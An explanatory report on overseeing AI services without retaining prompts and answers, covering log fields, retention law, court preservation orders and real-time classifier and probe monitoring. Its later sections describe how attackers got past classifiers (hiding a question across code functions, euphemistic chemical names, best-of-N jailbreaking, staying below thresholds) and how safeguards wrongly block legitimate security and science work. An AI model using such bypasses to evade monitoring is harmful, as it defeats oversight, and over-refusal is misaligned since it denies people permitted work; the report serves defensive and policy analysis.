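# Overseeing AI use without keeping the prompts and answers

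## What a log without content contains and what it must do

The companies that run large AI models, called providers, keep records of how people use the models. OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the largest. Their customers are organisations that give the model to their staff or build it into a product, and the people who type into that product are the users. The raw content is the text and any images or files sent to the model, the model's answers, and whatever an AI agent reads and writes through its tools. Providers store it for a while so that they can look for misuse, such as fraud or preparation for a cyberattack, and work out what happened when something goes wrong. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of traffic through its programming interface for up to 30 days, and these may hold prompts, answers and the results of automated checks.

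Many customers don't want anyone else to keep a copy of their prompts and answers. Banks, hospitals and law firms owe confidentiality to other people, and they would have to explain a provider's copy to regulators. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider processes a request and then stores neither the prompt nor the answer. In the summer of 2026, providers competed openly over how far ZDR could extend to the strongest models, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported. Where ZDR applies, someone still has to oversee the service using whatever records remain.

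### One request, logged twice

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent which machines on the company network still run an outdated file-transfer program. The table shows that request as a full log entry and as an entry without content. The values are invented, but the layout of the full entry mostly follows AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, which documents the logs that customers of Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models, can choose to keep.

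| Field | Full entry | Entry without content | Kind of field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 December 2026, 09:14:07 | same | metadata |
| Account | acct-20417 | same | metadata |
| User | 7c1e…a9 | same | hash of an email address |
| Session | s-88310 | same | metadata |
| Network address | 192.0.2.14 | same | metadata |
| Model | model-a | same | metadata |
| Length | 1,240 tokens in, 95 out | same | metadata |
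| Tool called | network_scan | same | metadata |
| Prompt | "Which of these machines still run the old file-transfer server?" plus a list of 60 machines | absent | raw content |
| Tool input and result | the 60 addresses; 3 matches | absent | raw content |
| Answer | the names of the 3 machines | absent | raw content |
| Automated check | cyber, score 0.31, allowed, checker version 7 | same | derived signal |
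| Fingerprint of prompt and answer | b20f…4d | same | hash |

Metadata are facts about a request other than its content, like the lines on an itemised phone bill, and they can be revealing. A sample event in AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* records a caller, a network address, a model, 18,694 tokens in and 356 out. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of an English word, so the caller probably sent about 14,000 words and got back a paragraph or two. The event doesn't show whether the long text was a merger agreement or a novel.

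A derived signal is something a program computes from the content and the provider keeps after the content is gone. In another of AWS's sample events, a filter found violent material with high confidence and blocked the request. The event contains none of the content the filter read. OpenAI classes such classifier outputs as metadata, which obscures a useful distinction between facts, such as the time of a request, and judgements, such as a risk score. A judgement can be wrong, and nobody can recheck it once the text is gone. It helps at least to know which program made it, which is why the sample entry includes the checker's version number. AWS warns that when several filters examine the same request, the event does not identify which filter produced which verdict. A flag is a mark an automated check places on a request or an account to indicate possible misuse; the score of 0.31 was too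 low to raise one.

A hash is a short value of fixed length computed from data. Changing one letter of a prompt produces a completely different hash, so anyone who still has the original text can hash it again and check whether the two match. Nobody can run the computation backwards, but anyone with the hash can guess at the input by hashing candidates until one matches. This is easy for an email address and hopeless for a page of original prose. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises customers to send a hashed username or email address with each request, so that the provider can follow one user without learning who it is. But an ordinary laptop can hash a million addresses in about a second, so anyone with a list of the customer's users could match names to hashes. The hash does reliably let the provider recognise the same person next time and block that person without blocking the whole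 customer.

Encryption, unlike hashing, is meant to be reversed. It uses a secret value, called a key, to turn a text into gibberish, and anyone who holds the key can turn it back. The two techniques work well together. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that approves or refuses the actions of AI agents and logs each decision. The log stores hashes of messages alongside the encrypted messages. After a set period, the gateway erases the encrypted messages, but the rest of the record remains and can still be checked.

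Leaving out prompts and answers is already normal in software monitoring. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard for recording requests to AI models, lists the model's name, the conversation's identifier and the token counts as regular fields, but makes prompts and answers opt-in, with a warning about sensitive information. AWS also leaves its full log off until a customer turns it on. Other fields can still reveal sensitive content, however. Customers can attach their own labels to a request, such as "Smith divorce". They can also supply a schema, a template for the answer's format, which OpenAI classes as "system data" rather than customer content. Anthropic's *API and data retention* tells healthcare customers to keep patient details out of schemas, because Anthropic caches schemas separately, without the protection it gives to messages.

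### What "no content retained" can mean

The phrase covers at least four arrangements. They differ in who could hand over the text if a request were made on 1 December and a court order arrived on 11 December.

A provider can't hand over prompts and answers it never stored. Under what Anthropic now calls Legacy ZDR, it keeps no prompts or answers at rest once it has returned the answer. But Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and if its automated systems flag a session, it may hold that session's inputs and outputs for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner marks as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's arrangement.

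The provider may instead store the text briefly. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for the company's most capable models from 9 June 2026, including for customers who previously had zero data retention. By default no employee can read the text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled path, for instance after a flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. The text would still exist on 11 December but be gone by 31 December, unless a flag or a legal duty requires keeping it longer. Calling this "not retained" would be a stretch, and Anthropic does not call it that, but customers comparing offers will see it listed alongside those that do not retain text.

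Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the text sits in cloud storage that the customer controls, while Anthropic's automated monitoring looks for patterns in it. Anthropic's documentation states that "not stored" here means "not stored by Anthropic", so a court that wanted the text would have to get it from the customer.

Finally, the provider may store the text in a form its staff cannot read. OpenAI offers a version in which encrypted content stays on its own infrastructure and outside human review, unless the law requires otherwise. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced that a variant was under development in which the customer holds the keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy of them. A court can make a provider produce text it is able to decrypt, but a provider without that ability would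 have to refer the court to the customer.

These differences matter more than the label. Once text is deleted, thieves and curious employees can't read it, but neither can investigators. The provider's staff can't read text in the customer's storage, but investigators can if the customer cooperates.

### Three jobs

Overseers have to stop misuse as it happens, find misuse that builds up over weeks, and establish afterwards what happened and who is accountable. They need the content for a very different length of time for each of these jobs.

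An automated check can stop misuse within seconds. The text is already in the computer's memory while the model works on it, so the check can read it there, block the answer if necessary, and then discard the text. ZDR does little to hinder this, and the systems that OpenAI already runs under ZDR work this way, evaluating each interaction separately.

Misuse that unfolds over weeks is harder to detect because it may not be visible in any single request. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. It adds that espionage and extortion campaigns become visible only when its classifiers analyse many requests together. Anthropic concludes that effective detection needs stored data, and that analysing each interaction separately and discarding it immediately is not enough.

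The conclusion is broader than the first example supports. Hundreds of near-copies from one account would probably leave a visible pattern of similar lengths and repeated refusals, even in a log without text. Stored scores can also help, without anyone rereading old prompts. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk, warns an organisation that repeatedly scores high, and withdraws access if this continues past a set time, usually seven days. Anthropic's argument does apply to a campaign in which every request looks harmless and scores low, because the log entries may then reveal nothing even when combined.

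Establishing what happened requires a different standard of evidence. A score of 0.31 justifies a second look at an account but is very weak grounds for accusing its owner. An investigator needs to know what the person asked, what the model did, and that nobody has edited the record since. Kodathala concedes a weakness of this sort in the *aiAuthZ* gateway, which holds the secret key each user signs messages with and could therefore produce a valid signature itself. The operator can rely on the record, but an outside adjudicator who does not trust the operator has no reason to accept it.

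### Who wants to know, and who wants to hide

Users mostly want privacy, from their employer as much as from the provider. But a user who is flagged for an innocent question may want to show exactly what they asked. Deleting the text removes evidence that could clear them, as well as any evidence against them.

Customers have to protect their own secrets and other people's. Anthropic mentions privileged legal material, non-public information and drug-safety reports, which only certain people may see. Customers also have reason to want monitoring, since some of the misuse Anthropic has observed involved login credentials stolen from its business customers. In addition, OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for their users' compliance with its policies.

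A provider can often decide which accounts to warn or cut off without seeing the text. In the system that OpenAI previewed, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer decides whether to share more to appeal or to help an investigation. Anthropic's customer-storage system also sends flags to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer's security staff now have an alert queue to work through. A provider will want to keep the exact score that triggers action secret, because anyone who knew it could stay just below it.

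An outside investigator or a court wants the actual prompts and answers, and has reason to distrust everyone who might supply them. The user may have lied, the provider's check may have failed, and the customer may employ the culprit while holding the only copy, as it does in several of these arrangements.

### An invented service

Whether a method works depends heavily on numbers, so this section uses one invented service as an example. Its 1,000,000 accounts send 10,000,000 requests a day, an average of 10 each. One hundred of the accounts are misusing the service. Each sends 40 bad requests over 20 days, two a day among eight harmless ones, so the service receives 200 bad requests a day.

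One account in 10,000 is bad, but only one request in 50,000 is, or 4,000 of the 200,000,000 requests the service handles over the 20 days. Within a misusing account, 40 of the 200 requests in that period, or one in five, are part of the misuse. This much higher rate is the arithmetic reason for looking at accounts over time.

The request about the file-transfer program could easily be one of the 40. Both a careful administrator preparing an update and someone planning a break-in would make it. Its metadata would also look ordinary, because the accounts engaged in misuse send ten requests a day, the same as the average account.

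Keeping all the text would not by itself solve this. At one minute per request, reading a single day's traffic would take about 167,000 hours, or nearly 21,000 people working eight-hour days. Oversight at this scale has to begin with automated checks, whether or not the text is stored. Stored text would be most useful after a check has picked out an account, because a reviewer could then read all 200 of its requests in three hours and twenty minutes.

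## Deciding what must be kept and what must be deleted

A company that has decided not to log prompts and answers must still decide what else to keep, and the law determines part of that. Safety laws in the EU and two US states require certain records and reports, while European privacy law requires companies to delete what they no longer need. The conflict between them is limited because the safety laws mostly require a record that something happened, and rarely the words people typed.

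### The EU's logging rules

The EU AI Act applies its logging rules only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A general chat service normally falls under neither annex, but if a bank builds a tool on the same model to decide who gets a loan, the tool is high-risk. The Act uses "provider" for whoever puts a system on the market under its own name, so the bank could be a provider while also being a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic. This report uses "system provider" for the Act's meaning. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system.

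*Article 12* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The log must help people notice when a system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use. The article does not mention prompts or answers. It lists compulsory fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a watchlist. For these systems, the log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. The operator may leave out faces that matched nobody.

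Other logs may still need to include some content. If a hiring tool recorded only times and scores, nobody could tell from the log that the tool was marking down applicants from one district. Article 12 requires traceability suited to the system's purpose, so a regulator could plausibly call such a log inadequate. The system provider might respond by recording the district and the main reasons for each score, without keeping the whole CV.

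Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires system providers to keep these logs for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* page gives the same minimum for deployers. Both rules cover only logs under the company's control, and data protection law can override both. If the request of 1 December had gone to a system covered by these rules, the company would have to keep its log entry until at least 1 June 2027, five months after a 30-day copy of the text was deleted. Storage would cost almost nothing, because six months of the invented service's traffic is about 1.8 billion entries, which at half a kilobyte each would fit on one ordinary disk.

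These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If the provider has sold one unit by then, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. A private firm's hiring tool that launches in November 2027 may therefore never need the log if its design never changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

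### Reporting incidents

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a system provider has 15 days to report a serious incident to national authorities. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and 2 days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The period runs from the day the system provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident. The first report may be incomplete. The system provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes.

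The article does not require the report to contain any prompts. But the company has to report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or probably did, and it may need the content to work that out. Suppose a hospital's triage assistant gives a patient advice and the patient dies at home. A log without content might show that the reply was 95 tokens long, but not whether it told the patient to stay at home. For deaths, a suspicion is enough to trigger the report, so the company could meet the reporting duty without knowing what the assistant said. It could hardly complete the investigation, though, unless the hospital had kept the conversation.

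Sources disagree about when this duty begins. An unofficial online edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026, whereas *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the postponed dates of 2027 and 2028. The central bank is probably right in practice, because the amending regulation postpones the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so for now the duty has almost nothing to apply to. Read literally, though, the regulation postpones only three sections of Chapter III, which do not include Article 73, in Chapter IX.

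Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required companies that build the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office.

California's SB 53 covers events far rarer than everyday misuse. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists tampering with a model that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that materialises, loss of control that leads to injury or major property damage, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote partly to comply with this law, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as a severe harm. The 100 accounts misusing the invented service would probably never lead to a report.

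When such an event occurs, the developer must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, specifies four items for the report, none of which is user content: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later, and the public cannot obtain it under California's public records law.

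New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The reports it requires contain the same four items, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher, but the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the deadline as 72 hours. The state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make further rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, so New York could still require more detail than California.

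Evidence of an incident can easily be gone before the report is due. Suppose a provider keeps text for 30 days, and on 28 December it discovers an incident that began on 1 December. California's reporting deadline is 12 January, but the text of the first request will be deleted on 31 December unless someone intervenes within three days. Under ZDR, the provider has no stored text to preserve. It can still learn of an incident in other ways; OpenAI's framework mentions staff, user complaints, regulators and the press. But the framework also commits OpenAI to determining each incident's root cause, scope and impact, which is much harder without the text.

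### Sexual images and the duty to report

US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they know of it. The report goes to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. The service must then preserve the reported material for a year. This period was 90 days until Congress extended it in 2024. ZDR is a contractual promise, so it can't override this duty. OpenAI therefore exempts flagged images from ZDR so that staff can review and report them.

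The statute does not require anyone to search. A service that deleted every image unexamined would break no reporting duty under it, because it would never know of anything to report. The exception to ZDR arises because OpenAI chooses to scan images, usually by comparing them with known material or using a classifier, and the law then determines what it must do with anything it flags. The exception covers only the flagged material and gives a provider no reason to keep the customer's other traffic.

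Since 2 December 2026, EU law has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the regulation's preamble, this includes a system built for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters, usage restrictions, abuse detection and complaint procedures. Under the preamble, companies should also correct misuse that they observe or that others report. An image service therefore needs some way to learn about misuse, but it could check each image as the model produces it and handle complaints as they arrive, without archiving everyone's pictures.

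### What privacy law requires companies to delete

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to any information about an identifiable person, and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act left it in force. Under its principle of data minimisation, a company may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Under storage limitation, it may keep data that identifies people for only as long as that purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days.

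Preventing misuse can be a legitimate purpose, so keeping prompts for 30 days isn't automatically unlawful. But the company has to show that it needs them, which depends on what else would work. Keeping prompts is harder to justify if checking each request without storing it would catch the same misuse. The campaigns in the invented service last 20 days, which is a reason to keep some data for about that long, though possibly only risk scores. It doesn't justify keeping everyone's prompts for a year.

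People can also ask a company to erase their data, and the company normally has one month to respond. People who use a service through a business account usually have to ask the business that holds the account, which decides what the data are for, and the provider must then help. Exceptions include data that a company needs to comply with EU or national law or to pursue or defend legal claims.

Here the two laws seem to defer to each other. The AI Act's six-month minimum gives way to data protection law, while the GDPR's right to erasure gives way to legal obligations such as the six-month minimum. The likeliest way out is that the GDPR exception reaches only as far as the legal obligation does. The AI Act generally requires a record of events, so the exception would protect the log entry and leave the prompt open to erasure. The result looks very much like the entry without content in the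 earlier table. (Deleting one person's entries must also leave the rest of the log verifiable, which takes some technical care.)

The user field in that table contains a hash of an email address. Under the GDPR, such data is usually pseudonymous, meaning that someone with additional information can still connect it to a person, although companies sometimes call it anonymous. When a user asks for deletion, for example, the company hashes the address they give and searches for the result to find all of that person's entries, which it could not do if the hash were anonymous.

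Whether a hash is personal data can depend on who holds it. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, that pseudonymised data may be personal for one organisation and not for another that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. This would rarely apply to a plain hash of an email address, because the address is so easy to guess. A customer could mix in a secret key before hashing and not share the key. The provider could then no longer guess the address, and would have a better argument that the hash isn't personal data in its hands. But the same log entry contains a network address and an account, either of which may identify the person.

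The fingerprint of the prompt and answer is harder to classify, because nobody can guess a long text the way they can guess an address. But if the fingerprint is stored with an account number, anyone who has a copy of the text can confirm that the account holder sent it. The cautious course is to treat the fingerprint as personal data for as long as it is stored with an identifier.

### The New York Times order

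A court can override a company's deletion policy, as an American court did with OpenAI's in 2025. The New York Times had sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the newspaper's articles without permission and that ChatGPT could reproduce them. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence, and argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might well delete the conversation afterwards, in which case OpenAI's routine deletions were destroying the most useful evidence.

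On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve, until further notice, all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order applied even where the user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI normally purged deleted chats within 30 days, but now had to store them separately. The order covered ChatGPT's free and paid consumer plans and ordinary API traffic. A user who tried to intervene called it mass surveillance. Wang rejected the comparison because the order only required a private company to hold data for a lawsuit. OpenAI also objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand on 26 June.

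*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts that the preservation order didn't affect ZDR customers because OpenAI had never stored their data. Such an order normally stops a company from destroying records but doesn't require it to create them. OpenAI said that its Enterprise and Edu versions of ChatGPT were also outside the order. It does store those conversations, so these customers were protected by the order's scope, which a judge could have drawn more widely.

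OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September, after 136 days, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside and continue preserving chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified. At the invented service's volume, an order of that length would have prevented the deletion of 1.36 billion requests.

The publishers also wanted conversations that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. OpenAI had objected that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. Even if that is right, up to 2,000 conversations would be relevant, so the publishers had good reason to want the sample, but the people behind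 the other 19,998,000 might reasonably object.

It is unclear how much storing text with the customer would have helped. In American civil cases, a party must hand over documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and a provider whose software can read a customer's storage might arguably have control of what is in it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had addressed this question when they announced such arrangements in August 2026, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

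### Privacy against accountability

The first reason to delete prompts and answers is that thieves can steal whatever is stored and courts can order the provider to hand it over. Short retention limits the damage, but at the invented service a 30-day archive would still contain 300 million requests at any moment. Staff are a smaller risk, because access controls like Anthropic's work fairly well against a curious employee. Users still have to trust the provider to enforce its own rules, though, and the provider can change them.

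People also hold back when they know that someone may read what they write. After Anthropic's 30-day rule took effect, many businesses declined to use the models it covers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks, declined to run its verified tests of one model because doing so would have exposed its private test questions. Retention deters legitimate users with confidential material, like the foundation, as well as the people monitoring is meant to deter, namely those planning fraud or a cyberattack.

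One reason to keep text is to help people harmed by misuse. Someone who has lost their savings to AI-written emails may need the provider's records to find out who produced them. Victims often have the emails themselves, and a provider that kept only hashes could look for a match, but it would find none if the fraudster had changed a single word before sending. Even a match would not show what the fraudster asked for or whom else they targeted.

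Wrongly accused users may need the text even more, to clear themselves. They can keep their own copy, but a provider has no particular reason to believe a copy from someone it suspects unless it kept something to check the copy against. Under the GDPR, a person who needs data for a legal claim can ask a company to keep it after the company no longer needs it. But the request has to arrive before the company deletes the data, and people often learn of an accusation too late.

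Regulators have perhaps the weakest claim to the text of ordinary requests, because the reporting laws don't require it. Their problem is that a company could obey every logging rule and have no logs left by the time anyone investigates. Companies must keep logs for at least six months, but under the 2026 amendments the AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement. Keeping everyone's logs for longer would solve this, but it would also mean holding years of data about people no regulator will ever ask about.

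On balance, it seems better to delete the text of ordinary traffic and keep text once there is a specific reason to suspect an account. At the invented service, 49,999 of every 50,000 requests are harmless, and storing their text mostly creates risk. Suppose the provider kept text only from flagged accounts, and its check flagged all 100 misusing accounts plus one innocent account in a thousand. It would hold the text of about 1,100 accounts, or 330,000 requests over 30 days instead of 300 million. But it would keep text only after the flag, so if the flag came on an account's thirtieth bad request, the text of the first 29 would already be gone. The provider would have to reconstruct those requests from whatever else it had recorded.

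### The log, field by field

The table applies these rules to the sample log entry. References to the AI Act assume that the system is high-risk and the postponed dates have passed. Where the GDPR restricts a field, it usually forbids keeping it without a need or for longer than needed, and only rarely forbids it outright.

| Field | Duty to keep it | Limit on keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | AI Act, in effect; start and end of use are compulsory for remote biometric identification | GDPR storage limitation |
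| Account, session, network address | none by name; AI Act if needed to trace a risk | GDPR minimisation, storage limitation and erasure |
| Hash of email address | none by name | same, because it is usually still personal data |
| Model and checker version | AI Act, where needed to notice substantial changes | little, unless linked to a person |
| Length | none by name | GDPR, while linked to an account |
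| Tool called | AI Act, if the tool's use could present a risk | GDPR, while linked to an account |
| Risk score or flag | AI Act, if needed to identify a risk | GDPR, which also requires personal data to be accurate |
| Prompt, answer, tool input and result | matched input data for remote biometric identification; anything under a court's preservation order | ZDR contracts; GDPR minimisation, storage limitation and erasure |
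| Apparent child sexual abuse material | US federal law: report it, then preserve it for a year | criminal law forbids possession outside the reporting process |
| Fingerprint of prompt and answer | none | GDPR, while linked to an identifier |
| Name of the person who verified a match | AI Act, for remote biometric identification only | GDPR storage limitation |

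## Checking each request before its content is discarded

An automated check reads each request before the server discards it. The check is usually a classifier, a model trained to estimate how likely a text is to belong to a category such as help with a cyberattack. It scores the prompt on arrival and keeps scoring the answer as the AI model writes it. If the score rises above a threshold chosen by the provider, the server cuts off the answer; otherwise, the user notices nothing. Either way, the server logs a label, a score and perhaps a severity rating, then clears the text from memory.

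### Kinds of check

The most direct design uses separate language models as classifiers. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), one classifier checked prompts and another checked answers. The pair added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the main model. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to get past a pair of classifiers that check prompts and answers separately. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through the functions of a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, so that the prompt looked like ordinary code. The attacker could also have the model call chemicals "food flavorings", which looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. Such tricks also make the model less capable. One cut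 Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. When testers tried to break both systems, the new one had less than half as many serious breaches per attempt, but it cost 50% more to run.

Another design needs less computation because it reuses what the main model has already computed. At every token, the model produces long lists of numbers called activations, and a small classifier called a probe can learn which patterns in them accompany harmful content. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a simple probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

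Probes used to be the less accurate option, but that may be changing. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe they built for Beam, a model made by their company, Reflection AI. They divided recorded agent sessions into passages, each covering one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each passage separately so that the probe could learn to distinguish a harmful request from the refusal that follows it. The probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text, and it reduced the main model's output speed by only 0.6% when it ran on an extra processor. The developers had set the threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of deliberately difficult harmless sessions. That figure does not estimate the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, most of which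 has nothing to do with hacking.

Large providers now tend to combine these designs in stages. In Anthropic's latest published system, which screens for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, a probe monitors all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. The combination works well partly because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes, whereas two text classifiers tend to make the same ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a variant in which a language model examines only the cases that score between two thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast first stage that only checks whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, followed by a slower model that reasons about whether the answer breaks OpenAI's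 rules.

Anthropic ran its staged system on real traffic for a month from December 2025 without acting on the verdicts. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries. It used 3.5% as much computation as the older pair of classifiers, which is probably around 1% of the main model's own computation. Testers found one serious breach in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours.

More thorough monitoring requires much more computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's internal monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. That system looks for misbehaviour by the model rather than by users, and in its later stages, AI investigators examine a whole session.

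The provider also has to decide whether the user should wait for the check. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents software that allows either choice. A probe can run in line with the model and abort a request before the next token, or it can run alongside the model, which adds no delay but may produce a verdict too late. An operator can also set a time limit on an in-line probe, and must then choose whether a request that exceeds it goes through unchecked ("fail-open") or stops ("fail-closed"). Under ZDR nobody can check such a request later, so the log should at least record that the check did not finish.

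For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI's system pauses the answer on the user's screen when a probe is triggered. A second check is run to determine whether the answer is harmful, and the system then either resumes the answer or ends it permanently.

### Why most flags are wrong

Misuse is even rarer than these errors. Suppose the invented service installs a check that catches 90% of bad requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It catches 180 of the day's 200 bad requests, but it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,800 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

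Anthropic's rate of 0.05% would make little difference. It would produce 5,000 flags a day, and 96% of them would be wrong even if they included all 200 bad requests.

This would be manageable if the text were kept. At a minute per request, about 21 people could read all 10,180 flagged requests in a working day and pick out the 180.

Without the text, the provider could simply act on every flag. If it only blocks the answer, about 10,000 harmless requests a day meet an unexplained refusal, which is annoying but tolerable. Closing accounts is another matter. If the errors fell at random, an innocent account sending 200 requests over 20 days would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag. A provider that closed accounts at the first flag would close about 181,000 innocent ones in order to catch 100. (Adding up an account's flags over time works much better.)

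The errors would fall repeatedly on people like security engineers and virologists, whose honest work most resembles misuse. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that its safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When OpenAI's monitor for model misbehaviour pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the programming interface stops.

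The provider could instead raise the threshold, or run a second automated check before the server deletes the text. The table compares these options using invented error rates.

| Check | Bad requests flagged per day | Harmless requests flagged per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 180 | 10,000 | 1.8% |
| Higher threshold: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 120 | 1,000 | 11% |
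| Original plus a second check that keeps 95% of true flags and removes 95% of false ones | 171 | 500 | 25% |

The higher threshold lets through 80 bad requests a day instead of 20. Adding a second check lets through only nine more than the original, and it does part of a human reviewer's job. But this calculation holds only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, which is a good reason to pair a probe with a text classifier. Even with both checks, three flags in four are wrong. For half the flags to be right while still catching 180 bad requests, a check could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 56,000.

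Outside tests also show how hard it is to reduce both kinds of error at once. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. These figures include both the model's own refusals and blocks by the classifiers.

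Finally, the provider could ask the customer, who may have kept the text. That should work well if the customer is a bank and the flag concerns one of its employees, but it would work badly if the customer is one person working alone, who will naturally say the request was innocent.

### What is lost with the text

Suppose the check had scored the question about the file-transfer program 0.92 and blocked it. Earlier messages might have shown a reviewer that the employee was working through a maintenance ticket. With only the log, the reviewer would see a high score and a scanning tool, just as they would for an attack.

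Appeals have the same problem, because the provider can't explain which words triggered the decision and the user doesn't know what to rebut. OpenAI says that because its monitoring for misbehaving agents complies with ZDR, a detailed explanation of why the system stopped a conversation is not always available. A user who kept a copy can submit it, and the provider can rerun the same version of the check on it, which is another reason to log the version number and keep old versions of the classifier. The provider still has to establish that the copy is genuine.

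Missed misuse is harder to study than false flags. At the invented service, the original check misses 20 bad requests a day among nearly 10 million unflagged ones. Even if the provider stored the text, a reviewer would have to read about 500,000 unflagged requests to find each bad one. Storage would mainly help by letting the provider search again once it knows what to look for.

Suppose that on 20 December someone reports a new jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past the classifier. A provider with 30 days of text could update its classifier, run it over 300 million old requests and find out who had already used the jailbreak. If the new classifier were a probe, this search would take a lot of compute, because the provider would have to rerun the main model on the old text to recreate the activations. Under ZDR, the provider could only watch for the jailbreak from then on. Forrester's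 *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists catching new jailbreaks and reducing false positives among Anthropic's stated purposes for keeping the text of its most capable models.

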